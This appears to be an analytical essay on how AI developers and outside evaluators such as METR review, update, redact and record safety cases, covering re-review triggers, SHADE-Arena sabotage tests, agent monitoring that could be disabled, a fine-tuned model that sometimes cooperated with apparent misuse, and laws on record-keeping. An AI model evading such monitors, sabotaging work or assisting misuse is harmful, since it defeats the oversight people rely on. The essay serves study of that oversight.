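| Safeguards outside the model still work. | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether it can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. |
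| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing. | The company uses a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see its behaviour. |
| Progress is gradual. | Training uses at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as for the previous covered model. |

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, and Anthropic warns that even a small amount can significantly change the model's behaviour. It therefore expects the first trigger to apply to nearly all new models. The exception is a small "patch" that uses less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic has good reason to think won't substantially change the relevant behaviour. For a model built on the same base with similar methods at a similar scale, Anthropic suggests a lighter audit with automated behavioural tests, a review of the training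 data and SHADE-Arena.

The numerical triggers in the table are easier to check than a phrase like "major new concerning findings", but they are reliable only if the underlying test is sound. Anthropic privately disclosed methodological problems with SHADE-Arena to METR. If Anthropic fixes the test, it also has to decide whether 60% is still the right threshold, because that number refers to the conditions in the original system card.

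Small steps can also add up without setting off the trigger for gradual progress. If Anthropic trains each of the next two models on four times as many episodes as its predecessor, both stay below the fivefold limit, but the second has had 16 times as much of this training as the original model. Anthropic avoids this problem for reasoning ability by comparing new models with Opus 4.6 itself. The table also doesn't name anyone responsible for watching for these events or set a deadline for responding to them.

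METR had one objection to the list. It wanted Anthropic to restore the 2025 pilot report's claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that plausibly gives the model greater opportunities for sabotage. Another company might have weaker safeguards, which would weaken Anthropic's argument that sabotage at other AI developers is unlikely. METR rated the omission a significant issue, and it was still open in the March review.

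The claim may have become hard to make, since Anthropic says in the same report that it expects major technology companies to use Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree, including "in some cases, other frontier AI developers". Anthropic hasn't publicly explained the omission. If it dropped the claim because it could no longer support it, telling readers was even more important than if it had left the claim out by mistake.

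When a new model falls outside the scope of the previous risk report, its system card can provide an update. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy requires the company to discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects the previous report. The Mythos Preview card includes a section on this, which helps readers, but METR's review of the old report doesn't cover that section.

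### DeepMind's testing intervals

Google DeepMind handles the same problem by setting an *alert threshold* some margin below each *critical capability level*, the level at which a model could pose a severe risk. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either, according to Barrett and colleagues, who cite the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

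Whether this is safe depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose that the alert threshold is *a*, the critical level is *c*, and scores rise by *g* points a month. For a model just below the alert threshold, the assumption holds for *t* months if

*g* × *t* < *c* − *a*

If the alert threshold is 12 points below the critical level and scores rise 3 points a month, DeepMind would have to test again within four months. But a single training run that adds 15 points would take a model from just below the alert threshold past the critical level.

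The reviewers objected that DeepMind is working to improve many of the relevant abilities. Situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to develop abilities that would invalidate its safety case. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to add an argument stating what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

This seems right, but regular tests are still needed. A company may miss a trigger on its own list, and a fixed test date then limits how long the mistake lasts.

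### Dynamic safety cases

In a *dynamic safety case*, the developer links important claims to indicators it monitors. If an indicator crosses a threshold, someone has to review the affected claims again. The developer chooses the thresholds in advance, names the person who must respond, and decides whether the model stays in use in the meantime.

In the invented case, the claim that staff will stop an intrusion in time could have two indicators. One is the model's shortest time to complete any of the 40 tasks, which the testers rerun for every new version. The other is the time staff take to find planted intrusions, which can rise if the team loses people, even if the model stays the same. Staff need up to two hours, so a two-hour threshold for the model would leave no time to react. A four-hour threshold would start the re-review while the safeguard still worked.

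Thresholds also have to allow for chance. Suppose the company starts a re-review whenever the model solves 13 or more of the 40 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 25% solves 10 on average, but it would solve at least 13 in about 18% of test rounds. The company can avoid many unnecessary reviews by repeating the tests after a high score. It should still record the first score, or it could keep repeating the tests until it got the result it wanted.

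Anthropic's table of load-bearing claims is a manual version of this idea, since people have to notice the events and decide what they mean. Anthropic's monitoring could supply some of the measurements. According to the sabotage report, in February 2026 an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude produced for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and another model then removed common false alarms.

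A low count of incidents is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught any that occurred. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that by August, monitors were checking roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agents at some point and passing about 50 cases a week to researchers. It also says Anthropic admitted that the monitoring didn't cover all use of agents and could easily be disabled. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

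The same commentary describes how Anthropic, after several cyber incidents, raised its rating of misalignment risk in the August report. A dynamic safety case should lead to the same result sooner. The developer would mark the affected claims as doubtful when it learned of an incident, so readers wouldn't have to wait for the next report to find out.

### Corrections to the evidence

Sometimes the model stays the same but the evidence about it changes. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR fixed a problem in its calculations that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so an estimate of ten hours might now be eight.

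METR used time horizons in its own reviews of Anthropic's reports, so it should have checked whether the fix affected them:

- In the reviews of the sabotage report, METR's doubts about comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 rested partly on these measurements. It submitted the reviews on 4 March, so they probably used the old values. Someone should check whether the difference between the models still looks as large.
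- In the reviews of the automated-research section, METR relied partly on its own evaluations when it agreed that the risk was very low. It finished these in late April, so it may already have used the corrected values. Lower values would in any case support its conclusion.

In both pairs of reviews, METR lists its time horizons as evidence and gives a web address, but not the values it used. A reader who follows the link today may see different numbers from those the reviewers had. METR could have recorded the values and their date in one line.

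Searching for the term "time horizon" is an unreliable way to find the affected documents. Anthropic's sabotage report gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 3.3 minutes for solving maths problems without written reasoning, but that figure comes from a different benchmark, so METR's fix doesn't affect it. The search would also miss a document whose author relied on METR's values but wrote only "outside evaluations". A developer that links each claim to its evidence, as in a structured safety case, can follow the links from the corrected result to the affected claims.

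A correction that makes a model look less dangerous still needs a notice. A lower time horizon supports the claim that Opus 4.6 can't automate research, but it could also weaken one of METR's objections.

### Change logs in system cards

When an author corrects a document, readers with an older copy need to know what changed. Anthropic puts dated change logs at the front of some system cards, though some entries are more detailed than others.

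The log in the Opus 4.6 card has entries for 6 and 10 February. Most are small, such as replacing "model card" with "system card" on one page. But on 10 February, Anthropic also changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its description of a commitment to write sabotage reports for models more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic explains that this matches the wording of the original commitment in an earlier document. Still, "frontier" narrows what a reader of the first version would have expected, so the change deserves more attention than a typo. Because the log quotes both versions, anyone can see the difference and check the explanation.

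Anthropic also published a later copy at a different web address, with an entry for 17 February that updates a reported score. Both copies have the same title and are dated "February 2026", so a reviewer who cites only the title and month hasn't identified which score she read.

The Mythos Preview card is dated 7 April, and its first log entries are from the next day. Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. It also renamed its internal version of Epoch's index so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public one. Both changes fix the kind of confusion about configurations that a good record should prevent.

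Another entry concerns findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Anthropic corrected two sections of the card to match the latest version of the group's report. Documents that rely on a report should be updated this way after a fix like METR's. But the entry includes neither the old finding nor the new one, so a reader needs both copies of the card to judge whether the change matters.

None of these entries cites a review comment. A useful entry would give the comment's number, the old and new text, the reason for the change, and a list of other documents that use the corrected statement.

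### Reviewing each release or a family of models

Reviewing each release separately is clearest for readers, because each review covers the exact configuration released. It also catches unexpected differences in variants that seem almost identical to their parent model. Claude Gov, for example, is a lightly fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. Anthropic wanted it to refuse fewer requests, but tests showed that the model sometimes cooperated with apparent misuse beyond what the company had intended. Anthropic didn't consider this highly relevant to sabotage, and found little or no change in deception. Still, a reader who relied on the parent model's review would have missed the difference.

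The drawback is the amount of work. If a new model came out every 25 days and each review took 29 days, the team would fall further behind with every release. It would probably start reading less carefully, and the reviewers would spend much of their time on text they had already checked.

Reviewing related models as a family takes less work and leaves more time for difficult questions, such as whether the tests would detect a deceptive model. But this approach relies on triggers, and the developer, which may have a release date to meet, is usually the first to know whether one has occurred. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument from the good behaviour of earlier models can't show in advance that all future models will be safe.

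Anthropic currently combines the two, using system cards and periodic risk reports. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked that a gap of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

A workable compromise would be for outside reviewers to fully review each model family at fixed intervals and whenever a trigger is met. For every other release, a reviewer who took part in the last full review would check the list of configuration differences and the marks on the closed comments. The developer should also limit how many releases can rely on one full review, because small updates to a model add up, as interim changes to a document do.

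A company may want to release the new model before this smaller check is finished. In that case, it should state in the new model's system card that the outside review covers only the older model, and list the comments that nobody has yet carried over.

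## Confidential comments, redaction and the duty to keep records

A public list of the comments that nobody has carried over to a new model could also help an attacker. In the invented case, one such comment describes how the cloud provider's customers could exploit the missing filter. The company could reasonably leave this comment out of its system card until the provider installs the filter, but the risk of an attack never justifies deleting the comment from the company's own files.

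### Reasons for withholding part of a record

Of the reasons to redact, misuse risk is the easiest to accept. The logs behind the comment on the 11 unfinished runs list the commands the model used to attack a network. A criminal could copy these commands, so the company can withhold them. But the comment itself mentions only that the runs ended early, so the company can publish it in full. Even when a comment describes an attack, the company can safely disclose that a reviewer made a mandatory objection about misuse and whether she accepted the answer.

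Security redactions cover details of the developer's own defences, such as which sessions the monitors flag and when nobody is watching. Describing a gap in these defences does little harm once the developer has fixed it, so each security redaction needs a date for reconsidering it.

Redactions for trade secrets are harder to limit, because almost any detail of how a company trains its models is of some use to a competitor. An author can often replace the secret with something vaguer, such as "more than twice as much training" instead of the exact figure. A bad test result isn't a trade secret just because it may drive customers away, since a company that could withhold whatever hurts sales could withhold every serious comment.

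The last reason for withholding comments is to protect reviewers' candour, as the EPA's inspectors wanted to do at Carlsbad. This can justify withholding names, and perhaps rough first thoughts that a reviewer dropped herself. It doesn't justify withholding the substance of a mandatory comment, because someone relied on the answer to it when approving the document. Readers also need some idea of who objected. The public record could describe the reviewer as "a network-security specialist who did not work on the tests" and give her name only to the auditor, although in a small company her colleagues will guess who she is.

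A developer can apply these reasons to each comment separately. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, which METR assigns according to how sensitive the information is. A developer that gave each comment a level could restrict one that mentions a password without restricting the other 39 in the same review.

### METR's four tests for redactions

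In 2025, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted text of its pilot sabotage report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR applied four tests to them, and later applied the same tests to the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report.

| Test | What METR asks | Result for the five redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company cut, and how much? | Five passages, each with a footnote to mark it |
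| Justification | Does METR agree with the public reasons? | Mostly. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one. |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, but Anthropic could publish some of one passage at little cost. |
| Materiality | Do the cuts matter to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report? | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions. |

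METR found that one of the four passages redacted as "intellectual property" contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the fifth redacted passage "public safety and operational security". These corrections are small, but making them required access to the redacted text.

The answer on materiality doesn't quite address the question, because a redacted passage could matter to one of METR's disagreements without changing METR's overall conclusion. A verdict on each of the five redactions would have been clearer and still short.

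A redaction can be both material and justified. In the pilot report, Anthropic cut details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR considered two of these cuts material to its own assessment: the estimates of effective compute and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It thought both cuts were appropriate, and Anthropic added a summary at METR's request to make up for them. The materiality test is therefore most useful for deciding how much a company has to tell readers about what it removed.

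The tests also cover only text that was once in the report, so a company could pass all four by never writing the awkward facts into it. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic's private answers to its questions about Opus 4.6 should have been public. For a review record, someone should apply the same tests to the correspondence.

### Publication review and the veto

METR could see this material because it had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic. In return, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. For the pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for leaks of confidential information, and that approving conclusions about safety was not part of the review. METR reported that Anthropic made no modifications, and that METR changed no conclusions or tone because of the review.

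Anthropic had more power over the Opus 4.6 review. It could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that it had done so, but Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5. It described this as the only redaction and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. It also said that for future reviews it aimed to limit publication review to redactions and end the general veto.

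If a company can veto the publication of a review, that affects what readers can infer from published reviews, even when the veto isn't used. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviews would contain a critical issue, and companies block half of those 20. Readers would see 90 reviews, 10 of them with a critical issue, and would estimate the rate at 11% instead of 20%. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

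METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies, any of which could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR sent them the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that the report omits, without a note, several interesting details that supported its main claims. A short standard line at each redaction, such as "the company removed text here", would have left less to METR's judgement.

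On 20 October, METR followed its May 2026 review with one of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, still under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They expected different terms in future.

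Two more documents followed on 5 November. They show the effect of a right to redact without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening statement that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

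Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them on the same ground in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. This is a serious argument, because the same information is both a trade secret and a danger to the public. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since it would justify redacting nearly any fact about efficient AI research.

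The objection is that, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might read it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can check. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word for it if the evidence had pointed clearly one way. On METR's own tests, the stated reason for the redactions may well fit, but the redactions are plainly material, so the balance is much closer than it was for the five passages in the Opus 4.6 report.

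The redactions didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR says there that the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

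### Publishing every comment

Some public bodies publish the whole exchange of comments and responses. The US Department of Energy did so in February 2002, when it released a separate comment-response document with its final environmental impact statement for Yucca Mountain. It had received well over 10,000 comments on its drafts through letters, emails and public hearings, and it sorted them by subject, such as transport or the long-term performance of the repository. It answered some comments individually. Where many people had made the same point, staff wrote a summary, noted how many comments it covered, and answered them together.

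The federal rules on environmental statements then in force required the department to answer comments. An agency could change the proposal, consider a new alternative, improve its analysis, correct a fact, or explain why a comment needed no further response. An AI developer could use almost the same list for its dispositions of review comments.

Grouping comments saves a lot of work but can lose the best ones. Suppose 30 people write that the network-intrusion tests look too easy, and one writes that 11 of the runs ended early. If the authors file all 31 comments under "difficulty of the tests" and reply that their tests follow common practice, they miss the only comment that gave evidence. Anyone who groups comments should let each commenter see which group theirs is in and say if it misrepresents their point.

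The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps comments separate. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments over three rounds.

| Draft | Who commented | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final | Governments | 3,158 |

The IPCC organises comments by chapter, page and line, with the authors' response beside each one. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that the authors considered the comments properly. The drafts are confidential during the review. After governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and responses together, so an outsider can look up a line in the second draft and see who objected to it.

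Publication doesn't guarantee good answers. Readers of a response such as "taken into account" learn that something may have changed, but not what. The IPCC's authors had some excuse, because they had so many comments to answer. At five minutes each, 78,007 responses would take 6,500 hours, or about 28 hours for each of the report's 234 authors. Answering two dozen comments from METR in writing would take two hours at the same pace.

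Neither body is a perfect model for AI developers. Climate drafts don't contain instructions for breaking into a network, and reviewers know in advance that their comments will be public. People who would only have objected in private may not have taken part, so a large number of comments is weak evidence that openness doesn't harm candour. But companies can easily copy the IPCC's timing by keeping comments confidential while they are being debated and publishing them afterwards.

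### Registers, sealed records and dated hashes

A developer that can't publish everything could publish a register with one line for each comment. The table below shows three lines from a register for the invented company's new model.

| Comment | Title | Class | Disposition | What the company withholds, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Failed runs that ended early | Mandatory | Accepted. See section 4.1 and the summary. | Nothing |
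| 4 | A safeguard that doesn't cover all customers | Mandatory | Accepted. All customers now have it. | The method of attack, until 1 December (misuse) |
| 9 | Comparison with the previous model's training | Non-mandatory | Rejected, with reasons | Training figures (trade secret) |

A reader learns how many objections there were, how serious they were, and how the authors dealt with them. The title is the weak point, because an author who wanted to hide comment 4 could give it a useless title such as "Wording in section 5", while a fully informative title would reveal the attack. The reviewer should therefore approve the title of her own comment, just as she accepts its disposition.

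The company would keep the complete comments in a sealed record and let an auditor read them. She could check whether each title is fair, whether the reason for withholding is true, and whether the disposition matches the final text. She should examine the withheld entries most closely, because readers can check the others themselves. Her public report could then include specific findings, such as "I read all 14 withheld comments. In two of them, the stated reason did not apply." She would need access that the company can't restrict partway through the audit. If the agreement excludes legally privileged documents, for instance, a company might keep an awkward comment from her by sending it through its lawyers.

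Publishing a hash of the sealed record on the day of approval would prevent the company from quietly rewriting the record before the auditor arrives. One hash for the whole file has a drawback, however. To let the public check a single comment later, the company would have to release everything. It can avoid this by publishing a separate hash for each comment in the register:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

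Here *c*ᵢ is the full text of comment *i* with its response, and *r*ᵢ is a long random string that the company stores with it. Without the random string, an outsider could test guesses. If an entry contained only the word "accepted" or "rejected", they could hash both words and see which matched. When comment 4 stops being sensitive on 1 December, the company releases its text and random string while keeping the other comments sealed. Anyone can then confirm that this is the comment the company recorded months earlier.

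A comment that the company left out of the register has no hash, so this method can't reveal the omission. Reviewers can find the omission if they each receive the register and check that all their comments are in it. Their nondisclosure agreements should allow them to say publicly that a comment is missing.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The laws on advanced AI say much more about tests and published documents than about review comments.

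California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. The report must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but need not include their objections. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

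New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. New York has since amended the act, largely following California's law, so developers should check the final text before relying on these requirements.

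The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter has the longest retention period of the three.

| Text | What developers must keep | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Information they redacted from documents the law makes them publish | Five years | Nobody outside by right. The state's attorney general enforces the law and could presumably demand it. |
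| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Tests and results, and the unredacted safety protocol with its revisions | Deployment plus five years | State officials could see the protocol. |
| EU code of practice | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office, on request |

None of these provisions mentions review comments. Suppose the invented company publishes draft 5 as part of its transparency report and redacts one sentence. Under SB 53, it has to keep that sentence for five years, but this rule wouldn't stop it from immediately deleting draft 3 and the reviewer's comment. Under New York's earlier version, it would have to keep the results of the repeated runs, but not the objection that led to them. An official could then see that the testers had run 11 tasks twice, but not why.

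The EU code comes closest to covering comments. It requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. Overruling a mandatory comment could reasonably count as a key decision, but a company could also argue that only the final approval does.

Illinois' SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who wants to know how a company reached its conclusions will probably ask for the reviewers' comments. But the duty to undergo an audit doesn't in itself establish how long the company must keep those comments, and a company that deletes them every six months would have few left to show an annual auditor. Developers in all these places would do better to set their own rule, such as keeping the full review record for as long as they keep the test results.

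### Anthropic's policy and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic has voluntarily committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to give external reviewers of a risk report an unredacted or minimally redacted copy. The policy requires an external review only in certain circumstances, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't requested one when thezvi wrote about the August report.

METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway. Its reviews appeared at least 50 and 66 days after the report came out, although the policy's 30-day period for outside comments may not have applied to them. By then Anthropic was selling a newer model family, so readers still had no outside opinion on the company's current models.

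In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators have less power than the companies they assess.

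Anthropic published its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would show that information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

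For this work, Anthropic has given up its veto. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted material. This is slightly more than METR asked for in March. But Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first still need its approval to publish. According to Reuters, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic could still block publication of a review of one of the report's most sensitive subjects. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

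Anthropic will pay its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Even if it could read every sealed comment, an auditor with such ties might be reluctant to report that one was missing.

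OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord.

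Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule could stop Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact. But if an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that her objection to a safety test went unanswered, Apollo can report the objection without OpenAI's attestation only if it finds other evidence, such as a written comment that someone at OpenAI has kept.
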